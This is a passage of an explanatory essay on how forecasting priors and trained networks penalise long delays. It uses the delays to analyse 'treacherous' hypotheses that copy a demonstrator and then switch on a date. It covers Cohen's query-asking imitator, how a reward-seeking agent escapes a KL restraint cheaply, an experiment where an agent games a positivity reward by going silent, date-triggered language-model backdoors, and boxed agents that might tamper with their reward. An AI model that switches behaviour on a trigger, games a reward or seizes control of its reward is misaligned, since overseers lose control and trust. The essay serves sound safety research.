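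2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight. A hypothesis belongs to the leading set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses.
3. For each possible action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the leading set gives it, and acts with that probability.
4. If the hypotheses disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

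As long as the true hypothesis is in the leading set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. A treacherous hypothesis in the same set can lower the probabilities of good actions and cause a query, but it cannot make a harmful action more likely. The method therefore does not need to identify the treacherous hypothesis.

In a toy example, the demonstrator is a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. There are 3^12 = 531,441 hypotheses about the clients' tastes, and α is 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator averaged 487 queries per run, about one every 67 steps, and no client quit.

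Two theorems give the general guarantees. Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The probability that it always stays in the leading set is at least 1 − α/w, so α must be well below w. If θ_t is the probability of a query at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then the expected sum of θ_t³ over all steps is at most

|A| α^−3 (24/w + 12).

A bound on the sum of the cubed query probabilities is weaker than a limit on the number of queries. If the probability of a query at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6 over all time, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and would continue to query forever, though less and less often.

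The bound grows very fast with the length of the true hypothesis. Setting α to w/100 keeps the truth in the leading set with probability at least 99 per cent, and the bound is then roughly 24 million × |A|/w⁴. If w is 2^−K, each extra bit in K multiplies the bound by 16, and 100 extra bits multiply it by about 10^120. Each extra bit adds only ln 2, or about 0.7, to the limit on M's total errors.

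Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and do not know whether a better bound is possible. The toy example suggests that the bound is often extremely loose. If all 531,441 hypotheses start with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10^50, but the imitator made fewer than 500 queries on average. Cohen and colleagues' guarantees also require the true demonstrator to be among the hypotheses, which they acknowledge is unrealistic in many settings.

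### From a gap in bits to a number of queries

The number of queries the imitator needs depends on how many hypotheses each query eliminates. If hypotheses with half of the weight predict one action and the rest predict another, a single query nearly doubles the weight of the true hypothesis. In the bad case that Cohen and colleagues describe, one wrong hypothesis disagrees with the true one at step 1, another at step 2, and so on, so each query eliminates only one wrong hypothesis.

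Cohen expected learning to begin in the good case. Most hypotheses shorter than the truth would fail to predict, for instance, an ordinary paragraph of text, so ordinary data eliminate them quickly. The bad case can begin once the remaining rivals all predict well and differ only in when they depart from the truth. The truth's weight relative to these rivals then depends on the difference in length between the honest and treacherous hypotheses, which may be far smaller than the truth's full length.

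In the discussion, Cohen said it was acceptable for the number of queries to be proportional to the weight ratio. Christiano objected that a gap of 100 bits makes the ratio 2^100. Cohen replied that one query is enough to expose a single treacherous hypothesis, however much weight it has. Christiano answered that if a treacherous hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there would be many others like it, because there are about 2^100 ways to add bits to it without making it longer than the honest one. Cohen accepted this.

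The added bits must change the predictions, or one query will eliminate all the variants together. Different dates can do this, and they take few bits to encode. In delta code, 100 spare bits can encode any date up to step 2^88 − 1. There could therefore be a separate treacherous hypothesis, no longer than the honest one, for every second of a period 700 million times the age of the universe. In unary notation, 100 spare bits would cover only the first 100 steps. So although the delay accounts for a small part of any one hypothesis's length, a modest gap in length leaves room for an enormous number of rivals with different dates, because code length grows only logarithmically with the delay.

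Another participant in the discussion sketched an algorithm that shows the effect of the gap more directly. It assumes that each step has two possible answers, that each hypothesis makes definite predictions, that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, and that all the harmful hypotheses together have a weight of at most ε. The algorithm discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. It gives an answer without asking only if the remaining hypotheses all agree, or if those in favour outweigh those against by more than ε.

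While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the algorithm asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each query removes about half of the weight. This phase takes about log2(1/ε) queries. Afterwards each query removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more, and only about ε/δ of these can remain. The total is roughly

log2(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If the harmful hypotheses together weigh less than the honest one, the second term is less than 1. If they outweigh it by 20 bits, the second term is about a million. At 100 bits it is about 10^30, and a human answering one query per second would need trillions of times the age of the universe. This is a worst case, since many harmful hypotheses might share a date and one query would then eliminate them all. But the size of the worst case explains why Christiano cared about 100 bits in a trillion.

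### How little a Bayesian imitator resists a change

An imitator that uses the full weighted average of its hypotheses, without the leading set, would rarely follow a treacherous hypothesis of low weight when used alone. It becomes dangerous when someone uses it to restrain a second system that searches for high reward.

Developers do something similar with language models. They train a model to imitate text, then adjust it by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. To stop the adjusted model from acting bizarrely, they penalise its *KL divergence* from the imitator. This is the average evidence, measured here in bits, that an observer would gain for the adjusted model over the imitator by watching the adjusted model act. If the imitator would do something once in a billion times and the adjusted model always does it, the divergence is about 30 bits.

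Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that this restraint can be weak when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor with a description-length prior. Let U be the utility function that the second system maximises, and let E be an event that has never happened before and happens now. For any target v below the best achievable utility, there is a policy that does better than v and whose divergence from the imitator over its whole remaining lifetime is at most about

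K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits.

Here ξ is the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far. The search for a good policy takes the product vξ as an input. The constant d covers a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. Adjusting v can make vξ a simpler number, but this may mean accepting less utility.

The proof uses the three-part decomposition. For every hypothesis ν about the demonstrator, there is another that copies ν until E happens and then maximises U. The predictor adds nothing to the difference in length because ν already contains it. E is the departure condition, and the search for high utility is the harmful rule. If the sum above is Δ, the second hypothesis has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. Data from before E cannot change this ratio, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions until then. Summing over all ν shows that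 the imitator gives at least a 2^−Δ share of its weight to the possibility that the demonstrator will start to maximise U after E. A policy that is certain to do so therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits.

With Δ = 30, sampling actions from the imitator alone might produce this behaviour once in a billion attempts. A reward-seeking system with an allowance of 30 bits can produce it every time. The switch also adds this divergence only once, because the imitator predicts the new behaviour afterwards. Spread over a million actions, 30 bits is 0.00003 bits per action, which would hardly count towards a limit on the average divergence per action.

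This happens even if the human demonstrators would never behave that way. Bayesian training makes the divergence of the demonstrator from the imitator small, but that does not limit the divergence of a new policy from the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator never takes some action, while the imitator and the new policy both take it 0.5 per cent of the time. The new policy matches the imitator exactly, but its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

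More training data help very little. The bound does not depend directly on the amount of data, although more data leave fewer simple events without a precedent. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The growth is slow because round dates keep supplying simple new events. Reaching step 2^31 is unprecedented, for example, and once it has passed, the next suitable power of two is hardly more complex.

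The theorem shows that such a policy exists and takes few bits to specify. The policy is dangerous only if near-maximal utility is itself bad, as when a system can get the most reward by taking control of how people reward it. The paper assumes this and cites other work in support. It acknowledges that the Solomonoff prior is an unrealistic learning algorithm, but argues that a problem with ideally careful prediction should worry people who are building increasingly careful predictors.

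The researchers also tested part of the argument in an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator. The researchers capped the agent's total divergence over each 256-token conversation at 10 or 20 *nats* (about 14 or 29 bits).

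With the larger allowance, the agent used much of it early on to switch to saying nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. After the switch, staying silent used little more of the allowance. With the smaller allowance, the agent also shifted towards silence but could not sustain it. Longer conversations with the same total allowance did not weaken the effect, and at 20 nats a larger share of their turns were empty. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, preferred the unadjusted teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 89 per cent of comparisons.

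A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even this share of teachers in real conversations would answer a student with repeated silence, so they infer that the agent is further from human behaviour than from the imitator. The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can steer an imitator into a simple pattern at a low one-off cost. It does not test whether policies that maximise reward are simple in general, since silence is simple for other reasons, and the agent did not wait for an unprecedented event. (A later section looks at trained models that do change their behaviour on a particular date.)

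The paper proposes replacing the Bayesian imitator with the one that asks for help. As long as the truth stays in its leading set, that imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so any policy must diverge from it at least as much as from the demonstrator. A cap on divergence from the imitator is then as strict as a cap on divergence from the demonstrator itself. The drawbacks are that the imitator has to make queries, whose number depends on the gap in bits, and that nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator efficiently.

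*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) tries another approach, with an agent that considers it possible that rewards can be very negative, although the true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has much to lose from a novel scheme, and it hands control to a human mentor whenever its expected reward falls below a threshold. The safety theorem covers events that have a short description and that a program can recognise. The agent's own policy never causes such an event before a mentor has. Simple unprecedented events are also where the theorem about imitators gives the smallest penalty, so the guarantee applies where imitation restrains an agent least. It gives less protection against harmful events that take many bits to describe.

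## Which priors penalise long delays more heavily?

A description-length prior penalises only the length of a program. It ignores how much the program has to remember, how many states it passes through and how long it runs. A forecaster could penalise any of these instead, and some of the resulting priors give long delays far less weight. How much less depends on what a program must keep track of during the delay, so it helps to compare three tasks:

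- *One-off change*: print zeros for d steps, then ones forever.
- *Isolated pulse*: watch an input that is nearly always zero. When a one arrives, print a one d steps later. No second one arrives in the meantime.
- *Whole stream*: watch an input of arbitrary zeros and ones, and print every symbol d steps after it arrives.

The table gives the size of the smallest solution, with the figure for a delay of 20 steps in brackets. The bracketed description lengths use delta code and leave out the fixed part of the program.

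| What the prior penalises | One-off change | Isolated pulse | Whole stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length, bits | about log2 d (9) | about log2 d (9) | about log2 d (9) |
| Working memory, bits | log2(d + 1), rounded up (5) | log2(d + 1), rounded up (5) | d (20) |
| States of a finite automaton | d + 1 (21) | d + 1 (21) | 2^d (1,048,576) |
| Nodes of a context tree | 3d + 1 (61) | 2d + 1 (41) | 2^(d+1) − 1 (2,097,151) |

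The first row repeats an earlier result, because each program only has to contain the number d. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) uses a similar program in one of its proofs. This program runs another program until the latter has printed n symbols, then prints a chosen symbol and stops. It stores n in a simple code of 2 log2 n bits, which is short enough for the proof.

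### Memory and states

A finite automaton has a fixed set of states, and at each step its current state and latest input determine its next state. To produce the one-off change, it needs one state for each of the d steps of delay and one more to print ones.

The machine needs at least d + 1 states. During the wait it receives no new information, so its next state depends only on its current one. If it revisited a state, it would loop forever and the change would never happen. The isolated pulse also takes d + 1 states, one for "no pulse pending" and d for the number of steps since the pulse.

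The whole stream is much harder, because the last d symbols can form any of 2^d strings. Any two different strings require different outputs at some point in the next d steps. A machine in the same state after both would print the same symbols next, so one of the outputs would be wrong. The machine therefore needs a separate state for every string.

Each entry in the memory row is the base-2 logarithm of the matching entry in the states row, because m bits of memory can be in 2^m different states. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) use the same conversion in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, where they treat doubling the number of states as equivalent to adding one cell of memory. Delaying a change or a pulse by a million steps therefore takes 20 bits of memory, and delaying a whole stream by that long takes a million bits.

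A prior that halves the weight for each additional state penalises the one-off change just as unary notation does. A prior that halves the weight for each bit of memory penalises long delays less, but still much more than description length alone. Suppose a forecaster weights dated changes by delta code and then halves the weight for every bit in the counter. At one step per second, delays of ten years or more then receive one part in 50 billion of the total weight, instead of one in 27. The memory penalty grows only with log d, but it is added to the roughly log d bits already in the description, and the total weight of long delays depends on the sum.

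These figures apply to delays of a fixed length. The coin-tossing device from an earlier section, which switches off after 20 heads in a row, runs for 2,097,150 tosses on average. It needs 21 states, or five bits of memory, while a fixed delay of the same length needs more than two million states. A penalty on states can thus make long fixed delays almost impossible while barely affecting random waits of the same average length. Changes triggered by a condition also avoid the penalty if the program already has to track the quantity that triggers them, such as the water level in a tank.

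### Context trees

Context-tree weighting is a method of prediction and data compression that Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995. It bases each forecast on the most recent symbols and uses a tree to determine how many of them matter. The forecaster starts at the root and follows the branch for the latest symbol, then the one for the symbol before that, and so on until reaching a leaf. Each leaf has its own estimate of what comes next, based on what followed the same context earlier in the record.

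The method averages over all trees up to some maximum depth. In the prior, a fair coin decides at each node whether the tree stops there or branches again, so a tree with N nodes has a weight of about 2^−N. (Nodes at the maximum depth need no coin, because they cannot branch.)

For the isolated pulse, the tree checks the inputs backwards in time along a single path of zeros. If there is a one fewer than d steps back, the pulse is too recent and the forecast is zero. Only a one exactly d steps back gives a forecast of one. The path has d branching points and d + 1 leaves, so the tree has 2d + 1 nodes.

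Throughout the stream, only the symbol d steps back matters, but a tree of this kind must also branch on every symbol in between, which takes 2^d leaves. The forecaster has to learn the same fact separately at each leaf, so with a lag of 20 steps it must visit over a million contexts before its forecasts are good everywhere. With a description-length prior, 28 informative observations offset the penalty on a lag of a million steps, according to the earlier calculation.

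The one-off change needs a third branch at each node, for the start of the record, because a tree without it cannot represent the difference between a wait of five steps and a wait of 50. The path then has 3d + 1 nodes, so a tree that waits a million steps before the change has a weight of around 2^−3,000,000, which seems to make late changes very improbable.

The context-tree prior nearly excludes the hypothesis that a change must come on a particular late date, but it still gives an appreciable probability to a one after a long run of zeros, because no such run makes it certain that a leaf always gives the same symbol. After n zeros, the usual estimator at a leaf gives a one the probability 1/(2n + 2), even in a tree with no branches. This resembles Laplace's rule, which also makes a one certain to appear eventually. After ten years of zeros, the chance of at least one in the next ten years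 is about 29 per cent. Using delta code for the date of a change made such a surprise far less likely.

### Why a speed prior adds little

A program that waits ten years has to run for ten years, so a penalty on running time might seem a natural way to discourage long delays. Filan and colleagues study a prior that gives a record x the weight

S(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p) / t(p, x),

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to print x. Doubling the running time has the same effect as adding one bit to the program.

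The penalty barely disfavours delays, because any program that prints d symbols takes at least d steps. After a million symbols, even the program "zeros forever" has run for at least a million steps and lost about 20 bits, so only the delayed program's extra work affects the comparison. Filan and colleagues allow about n log n steps for counting up to n. For a million symbols, that is 20 times the minimum and adds 4.3 bits to the penalty. A well-designed binary counter needs fewer steps and slows the program only by a constant factor, because adding one changes fewer than two digits on average.

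The same is true of a whole stream. A program can store the last d symbols in a ring buffer and, at each step, read the oldest symbol and replace it with the newest. This takes a lot of memory but only a fixed amount of time per symbol.

The original speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, does penalise long delays more, for a reason that has little to do with speed. Filan and colleagues show that it is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to

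Σ 2^−2ℓ(p) / t(p, x).

Every bit of program length counts twice, so a date that takes 28 bits in delta code lowers the weight by 56 bits. If delta code is the only way to write dates, those ten or more years away receive about one part in 12 trillion of the total weight of all dates. Doubling the penalty on length and leaving out time would have the same effect.

A speed prior penalises programs that compute for a long time before they print anything. Filan and colleagues prove that the records no program can print within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t. A program that simulates a universe for 2^100 steps before its first output therefore loses 100 bits. A loss of that size could decide which program wins in the dispute between Cohen and Christiano about treacherous programs that simulate whole universes, but it would not affect a treacherous program that computes quickly and waits.

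### What speed priors can learn

Filan and colleagues also show that their prior can still learn. Their main theorem covers random processes whose probabilities a program can estimate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the record. If someone who knows the true probabilities has a total loss of L after n steps, the speed prior loses at most

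2D + 2√(LD)

more, where D grows no faster than log n.

If the sequence involves no randomness and correct predictions incur no loss, L is zero and only the first term remains. For a 100-bit program that needs n² steps to print n symbols, D is at most 97 after a million symbols, so the total loss is at most 194. Adding a change on a date that takes 28 bits to encode raises this limit by about 39, plus a little for the counter and the second rule. The limit keeps rising slowly as the record gets longer because the running time keeps growing, whereas the limit for the Solomonoff prior stays fixed.

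For Schmidhuber's prior, Filan and colleagues prove a logarithmic limit only for sequences without randomness. Their method of proof fails for random processes because of the double penalty on length, and they leave that case open.

Unlike the Solomonoff prior, both speed priors are computable to any desired accuracy. The known methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's version and doubly exponential time for the newer one. Neither is computable in polynomial time. If one were, a program could quickly produce a sequence that always continues with the symbol to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor would then be wrong at every step, which would contradict the theorems that limit it to about log n errors on sequences this easy to compute.

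The weight of the program that prints n symbols and then breaks the pattern limits how much probability the speed prior can give to the pattern continuing. If the pattern takes at most about n log n steps to print, the probability of a break after n symbols is at least a constant divided by n² log n. A better code for n would replace n² with roughly n log² n. With either code, the probability of a break falls no faster than roughly a power of n, while a prior based on unary notation would let it fall exponentially.

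### A prior that penalises memory during an episode

Cohen and colleagues' Boxed Myopic AI, an agent that talks to an operator in a sealed room, has a prior designed for a different purpose. An episode ends when the operator opens the door, so the agent gains nothing by changing the world outside, but it has to learn this. Suppose it considers two models. In the first, the reward is the number the operator types. In the second, the reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone outside might later alter. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit the record perfectly. An agent that believed the second might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that changes the stored number.

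Early versions of the argument used a prior closer to those in the table. According to *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the prior first depended on the description length of a world-model and then on its number of states. The argument also needed something called the "No Grue Assumption", presumably to exclude models that switch rules in the manner of Goodman's colour. The published version dropped that assumption and penalises memory, as follows:

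1. Each world-model is a Turing machine that reads the agent's actions and some random bits, and prints observations and rewards. It has two tapes for its own calculations, one with only ℓ cells and the other unlimited.
2. During an episode, the machine can move along the short tape but not along the unlimited one.
3. Between episodes it can use the unlimited tape freely, but it cannot print anything.
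4. The prior gives the model a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. A smaller β makes each cell of the short tape more expensive.
5. At the start of each episode, the agent picks the single most probable model and plans with it.

A machine could try to avoid the penalty by storing information in its states instead of on the short tape. The 2021 version closes this gap by replacing ℓ with

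Space = ℓ + log2(number of states).

It also divides the weight among all machines with the same number of states, which further reduces the weight of models with larger rule tables.

This is meant to make the agent treat the outside world as frozen during an episode. A model that tracks outside events during the episode needs room for them on the short tape, but one that defers this work until the episode ends can do it on the unlimited tape without penalty.

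### From the memory penalty to the theorem

A model is *benign* if its rewards for an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode have caused. The safety result relies on the *Space Requirements Assumption* that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more space than the true one. The reasoning is that any accurate model must describe the room, and describing the outside as well takes extra memory.

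The *Eventual Benignity* theorem then states that, as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent's chosen model is benign from some episode onwards approaches 1. The proof shows that the most probable model eventually becomes as accurate as required. If β is small enough, then with high probability this model also eventually uses no more space than the true model. By assumption, every accurate model that small is benign.

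To prove the second fact, Cohen and colleagues group all models that need more space than the true one. The probability that this group infinitely often fits the data c times better than the true model does is at most 1/c. So it is enough for the true model to start with more than c times the group's weight.

This can require a severe penalty. Suppose that, under the simpler version of the prior, the true model's program holds 2^−100 of the weight divided among programs. This argument requires β to be about 2^−107 to keep the chance of failure below 1 per cent. Each cell of memory then adds a penalty of 107 bits, more than the 100 bits for the whole program. A larger β might work in practice, but the proof would not cover it.

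A memory penalty has one clear advantage over description length against treacherous models. Christiano objected to Cohen that a short program can contain a longer subroutine, but a program always uses at least as much memory as any subroutine it runs. The length of the short tape is also fixed for the model's entire run. If a model behaves benignly for 10,000 episodes and then starts to simulate the outside world, it needs the longer tape, and so has the lower weight, from the beginning. The date of the switch takes few bits to write, but choosing a later date does not reduce the penalty.

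Cohen and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence for the assumption. For each of ten simple control tasks, they took the smallest neural network that performed above the median on a public leaderboard of learning programs. They measured a network's size by the width of its widest hidden layer and a task's size by the number of variables describing its state. The tasks with two or three variables had networks of width 20 and 8, while the two with 24 variables had networks of width 400 and 1,600.

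The trend is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence about the assumption because programmers chose these widths and nobody checked whether smaller networks would have worked. Two tasks with the same number of variables can differ fourfold in width. Cohen and colleagues present the exercise mainly to show that the assumption can be tested. They suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, which would be closer to comparing a room with the world around it.

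### Delays between episodes

The prior in Boxed Myopic AI penalises delays within an episode. A model in which something happens 1,000 steps after a pulse needs about ten cells of the short tape to count the steps, while a model that repeats a whole stream 1,000 steps later needs 1,000 cells.

There is no such penalty between episodes. A model can count episodes on the unlimited tape and change a single mark on the short tape when the count reaches 10,000. The memory penalty is the same whether the count is 10 or 10 billion, and specifying the larger number takes only a slightly larger rule table.

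Cohen and colleagues intend this, because what the agent does in one episode can influence the operator, who then leaves the room and affects the world, which affects later episodes. They note that this dependence can be arbitrarily complicated, so they use an unlimited tape to keep the true model among the candidates. The design makes late effects irrelevant to an agent that cares only about the current episode, but it gives no reason to think those effects are improbable.

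### The cost of being wrong about long lags

A steep penalty on long lags slows learning when the world contains them. Suppose that a chemical causes illness 30 years after exposure, and that each day of observation after the first cases appear gives 0.01 bits of evidence for the link. A lag of 10,957 days takes 20 bits in delta code, so a forecaster with a description-length prior accepts the link after about 2,000 days, or five and a half years. If the forecaster also halves a model's weight for each bit of memory it uses, and the model must store a daily record of exposure for 30 years, the extra penalty is 10,957 bits, which takes 3,000 years of observation to overcome.

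Priors that penalise each state or tree node penalise long delays more heavily. If a clean binary stream gives one bit of evidence per second and the prior halves the weight for each state, a lag of 30 seconds takes 34 years to find, and a lag of 60 seconds takes more than twice the age of the universe. A context tree with a maximum depth of 50 gives zero weight to any direct dependence on the 60th symbol back, so it can never find that lag from the contexts it uses.

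Boxed Myopic AI faces the same conflict between safety and learning. The agent sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions, so that it can learn from the results. Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of its probabilities of doing so add up to at most

η × Ent(w) / (w(mentor) × w(true model)),

where η is a constant that sets how readily the agent explores and Ent(w) measures the uncertainty in its prior. The true model's weight is in the denominator, so every further cell that the true model needs multiplies the limit by 1/β. With β at 2^−107, ten more cells multiply it by about 10^322. The actual amount of exploration may be far smaller, but the small β that the safety proof requires leaves almost nothing of the guarantee about learning speed.

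If the change happens only once, the forecaster cannot correct the mistake in time. Steep and shallow priors lead to nearly the same predictions during the years when nothing changes, though the steep prior gives those predictions higher probability.

### What evidence could justify a steep penalty?

The best justification for penalising long delays heavily is direct knowledge of the mechanism. Cohen and colleagues propose to build a room that keeps the outside world out of an episode, rather than asking the reader to accept on grounds of simplicity that it stays out. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by two layers of near-vacuum, two of concrete and a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The room can be in only a limited number of states, so a limited memory is enough to describe what happens in it. Similarly, an engineer who has read a device's whole design and knows that it contains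 no clock and only a few bits of memory has grounds for doubting that its behaviour will change on a fixed date years from now.

Without such knowledge, a forecaster would have to be almost certain that the steep prior is right to dismiss long delays. Suppose someone gives 99 per cent credence to a prior based on unary notation and 1 per cent to one based on delta code. The unary prior gives practically no weight to delays of ten years or more, and the delta prior gives them 3.7 per cent. The mixture gives them 0.037 per cent, or about one in 2,700, and nearly all of that weight comes from the delta prior.

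Past cases could reduce that doubt. The delta-code prior gives a probability of 84 per cent to delays shorter than a minute, while the unary prior gives them practically all of the probability. Each independent case with a delay of less than a minute is therefore about a quarter of a bit of evidence for the unary prior, and 40 such cases change the odds by a factor of about 1,000. The cases must resemble the one in question, though, and someone must have followed each of them long enough to see any late effect, because records covering only one year cannot contain a ten-year delay.

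## Do trained neural networks treat delay as cheap?

A formal prior assigns a weight to every program directly, but neural networks aren't built that way. A network is a fixed formula with up to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training usually sets them by *gradient descent*, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error (the gradient), then moves each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This process may never reach a program that has a short description.

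*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that neural networks are biased towards simple functions even before training, in a way that is compatible with Kolmogorov complexity. This gives some reason to expect a link with description length, but it does not settle how trained networks handle delays. Under a description-length prior, a delay adds only the bits needed to specify it, and there is no penalty for remembering the cause or finding the right program. A trained network must represent the delay in its parameters, retain information about the cause until the effect is due, and learn from feedback that the two are connected.

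### Representing a delay

The number of parameters a delay requires depends on how the network encodes time. *ELMUR* (Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) describes an agent with extra memory, based on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The agent uses a table with a separate entry for each distance in time between the current step and a stored item, up to a limit. Covering distances of fewer than D steps requires 2D − 1 entries, so the table grows in proportion to the delay, as unary notation does. All longer distances share the entries at the ends of the table.

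Other networks encode time as sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths, which work like the hands of a clock. Each additional wave can double the range of times that the network can tell apart, so the number of waves need only grow with log d. But a network can't necessarily use a compact code well. Waide and Lieck (2026), in *Decision Titan*, found that an agent with this code handled longer episodes less well than one whose time count restarted in every block of steps. They attribute this to time codes that were absent from the first agent's training.

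A network can also read the date from its input. Researchers have successfully trained language models to follow one rule when the prompt gives a certain year and another when it gives a later year, or when it mentions events from after a certain date. The models do not have to count steps or remember anything, because the prompt indicates the date. A rule that depends on the year 2060 should take about as many parameters as one that depends on 2030.

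These experiments show that a network can represent such a condition with little added complexity once trained to do so, but not that one would arise in training unprompted. The researchers supplied examples from both sides of the date and corrected the model on each one immediately, so training never had to work across a delay of years.

The number of bits needed just to represent a delay seems to grow logarithmically with its length, or more slowly, if the network has a compact code for time or can read the date. It grows faster if the network needs a separate table entry for each delay.

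### Remembering across a delay

Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov tested an agent's memory in a T-maze. At the start of a corridor, the agent sees a cue that indicates whether to turn left or right at the far end. They trained the agent to imitate correct behaviour, using three segments of ten steps each. It then turned in the correct direction every time in corridors of up to one million steps.

The agent's memory consists of slots. After each segment it updates only the slot that has gone longest without an update, replacing a share λ of the old content with new content. After k updates, the original content has a weight of (1 − λ)^k. With M slots and segments of L steps, it loses half of its weight after about

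M × L × ln 2 / λ steps

when λ is small. Eight slots, ten-step segments and a λ of 0.1 give a half-life of about 530 steps. Halving λ roughly doubles the half-life, and with λ at zero a filled slot never changes. Lengthening the memory of a single cue can therefore cost very little.

Other designs lose information faster. Waide and Lieck's agent stores memories in the parameters of a small network that it keeps adjusting during use. The agent must repeat a list of instructions in order after a wait. After training on waits of 96 to 100 steps, the best version performed perfectly on waits of up to 175 steps but had deteriorated by 200. They think the most likely cause is that later updates corrupt the stored instructions, even when there is nothing new to store.

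Remembering one cue can thus be almost as easy over a long delay as over a short one if the architecture protects stored items, but it gets rapidly harder as the delay grows if every update disturbs them. A network that must repeat a whole stream of arbitrary symbols after a delay still needs enough memory to hold all the symbols that arrive during the delay, as any machine does.

### Why gradients vanish over long lags

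Learning that a distant cause matters is a different problem from remembering it. A *recurrent network* carries information forward in a hidden state h, which it updates at every step. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the rule as

h_t = σ(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b),

where x_t is the input, W_h, W_x and b are parameters, and σ is a simple function applied to each number in the state. The difficulty with long lags arises as follows:

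1. Suppose that the input at step t − d affects the correct output at step t. To learn this, training must work out how the error at step t would respond to a small change in the state at step t − d.
2. That change reaches step t by passing through every state in between.
3. By the chain rule of calculus, the total response contains the product J_t × J_{t−1} × … × J_{t−d+1}. Each of these d factors measures how one state responds to a small change in the state before it.
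4. If every factor shrinks the change by at least a fixed proportion, the product shrinks exponentially with d. If every factor enlarges it by at least a fixed proportion, the product grows exponentially.

In a network whose state is a single number multiplied by w at each step, the gradient across a delay of d steps is scaled by w^d. Over 100 steps, this factor is about 0.00003 for w = 0.9 and about 13,800 for w = 1.1. Very large gradients make training unstable. The full gradient adds up the contributions from all lags, so when gradients shrink with delay, the long-range contributions can become negligible beside the short-range ones, as *The RNN Homunculus* (2026) notes.

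The same small network can represent a long delay but fail to learn it. With w set to 1 − 2^−20, which takes few bits to write, the network retains 37 per cent of its state after about a million steps. But if training starts at w = 1/2 and the lag is 1,000 steps, the gradient for w is proportional to 1,000 × 2^−999, or about 10^−298. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so training would never move w towards the value that solves the task.

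The *long short-term memory* network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, reduces the problem by adding new content to a memory cell and multiplying the old content by a gate between 0 and 1. If the gate stays at 0.999, 37 per cent of the signal survives 1,000 steps. According to *Mathematics of Data Science*, LSTMs still struggle with very long sequences in practice.

Livi (2025), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, calculates how much data it takes to detect a dependence at a given lag. If the strength of the training signal at lag ℓ is f(ℓ), the number of training sequences needed is roughly proportional to

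f(ℓ)^−κ,

where κ is 2 for ordinary Gaussian noise and larger for noise with more extreme values. The table applies this to three ways in which the signal might weaken, with κ = 2.

| Signal at lag ℓ | Growth of the data needed | Increase from lag 100 to lag 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9^ℓ | exponential | 1.4 billion times |
| 1/ℓ | polynomial | 4 times |
| 1/log(1 + ℓ) | power of a logarithm | 1.3 times |

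Only the last row resembles a description-length prior, which needs few extra bits to encode a long delay. Livi expects real networks of this kind to mix these patterns, typically with something like an exponential drop once the lag is long enough. For recurrent networks, the difficulty of learning a lag therefore seems to grow much faster than logarithmically with its length, although a good architecture can make the steep growth start at longer lags.

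Transformers avoid the long product by using *attention*. At each step, the network compares the current position with every earlier one in its *context window*, the stretch of input it can process at once, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. A position 1,000 steps back is connected to the present as directly as the previous one. If a network starts by attending equally to 1,000 positions, each has a weight of 1/1,000, so the signal from the most distant one is weak but usable. Attention can't reach anything before the window, and the computation in standard attention grows with the square of the window's length.

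### Memory and credit assignment

An agent that learns from rewards has to work out which of its earlier actions led to them. This problem, *credit assignment*, can be hard even for an agent with a perfect memory. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) separates memory from credit assignment. It defines memory length by how far back the relevant observations lie, and credit-assignment length as the number of steps before the best action has produced more total reward than any alternative.

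They then built two versions of the T-maze. In the passive version, the agent sees the cue at the start and has to remember it for the length of the corridor. But it gets an immediate penalty whenever it fails to move forward, so the credit-assignment length is 1. In the active version, the agent starts one step to the right of the cue and must first step left to read it. That step affects the reward only at the end, so the credit-assignment length is the whole episode.

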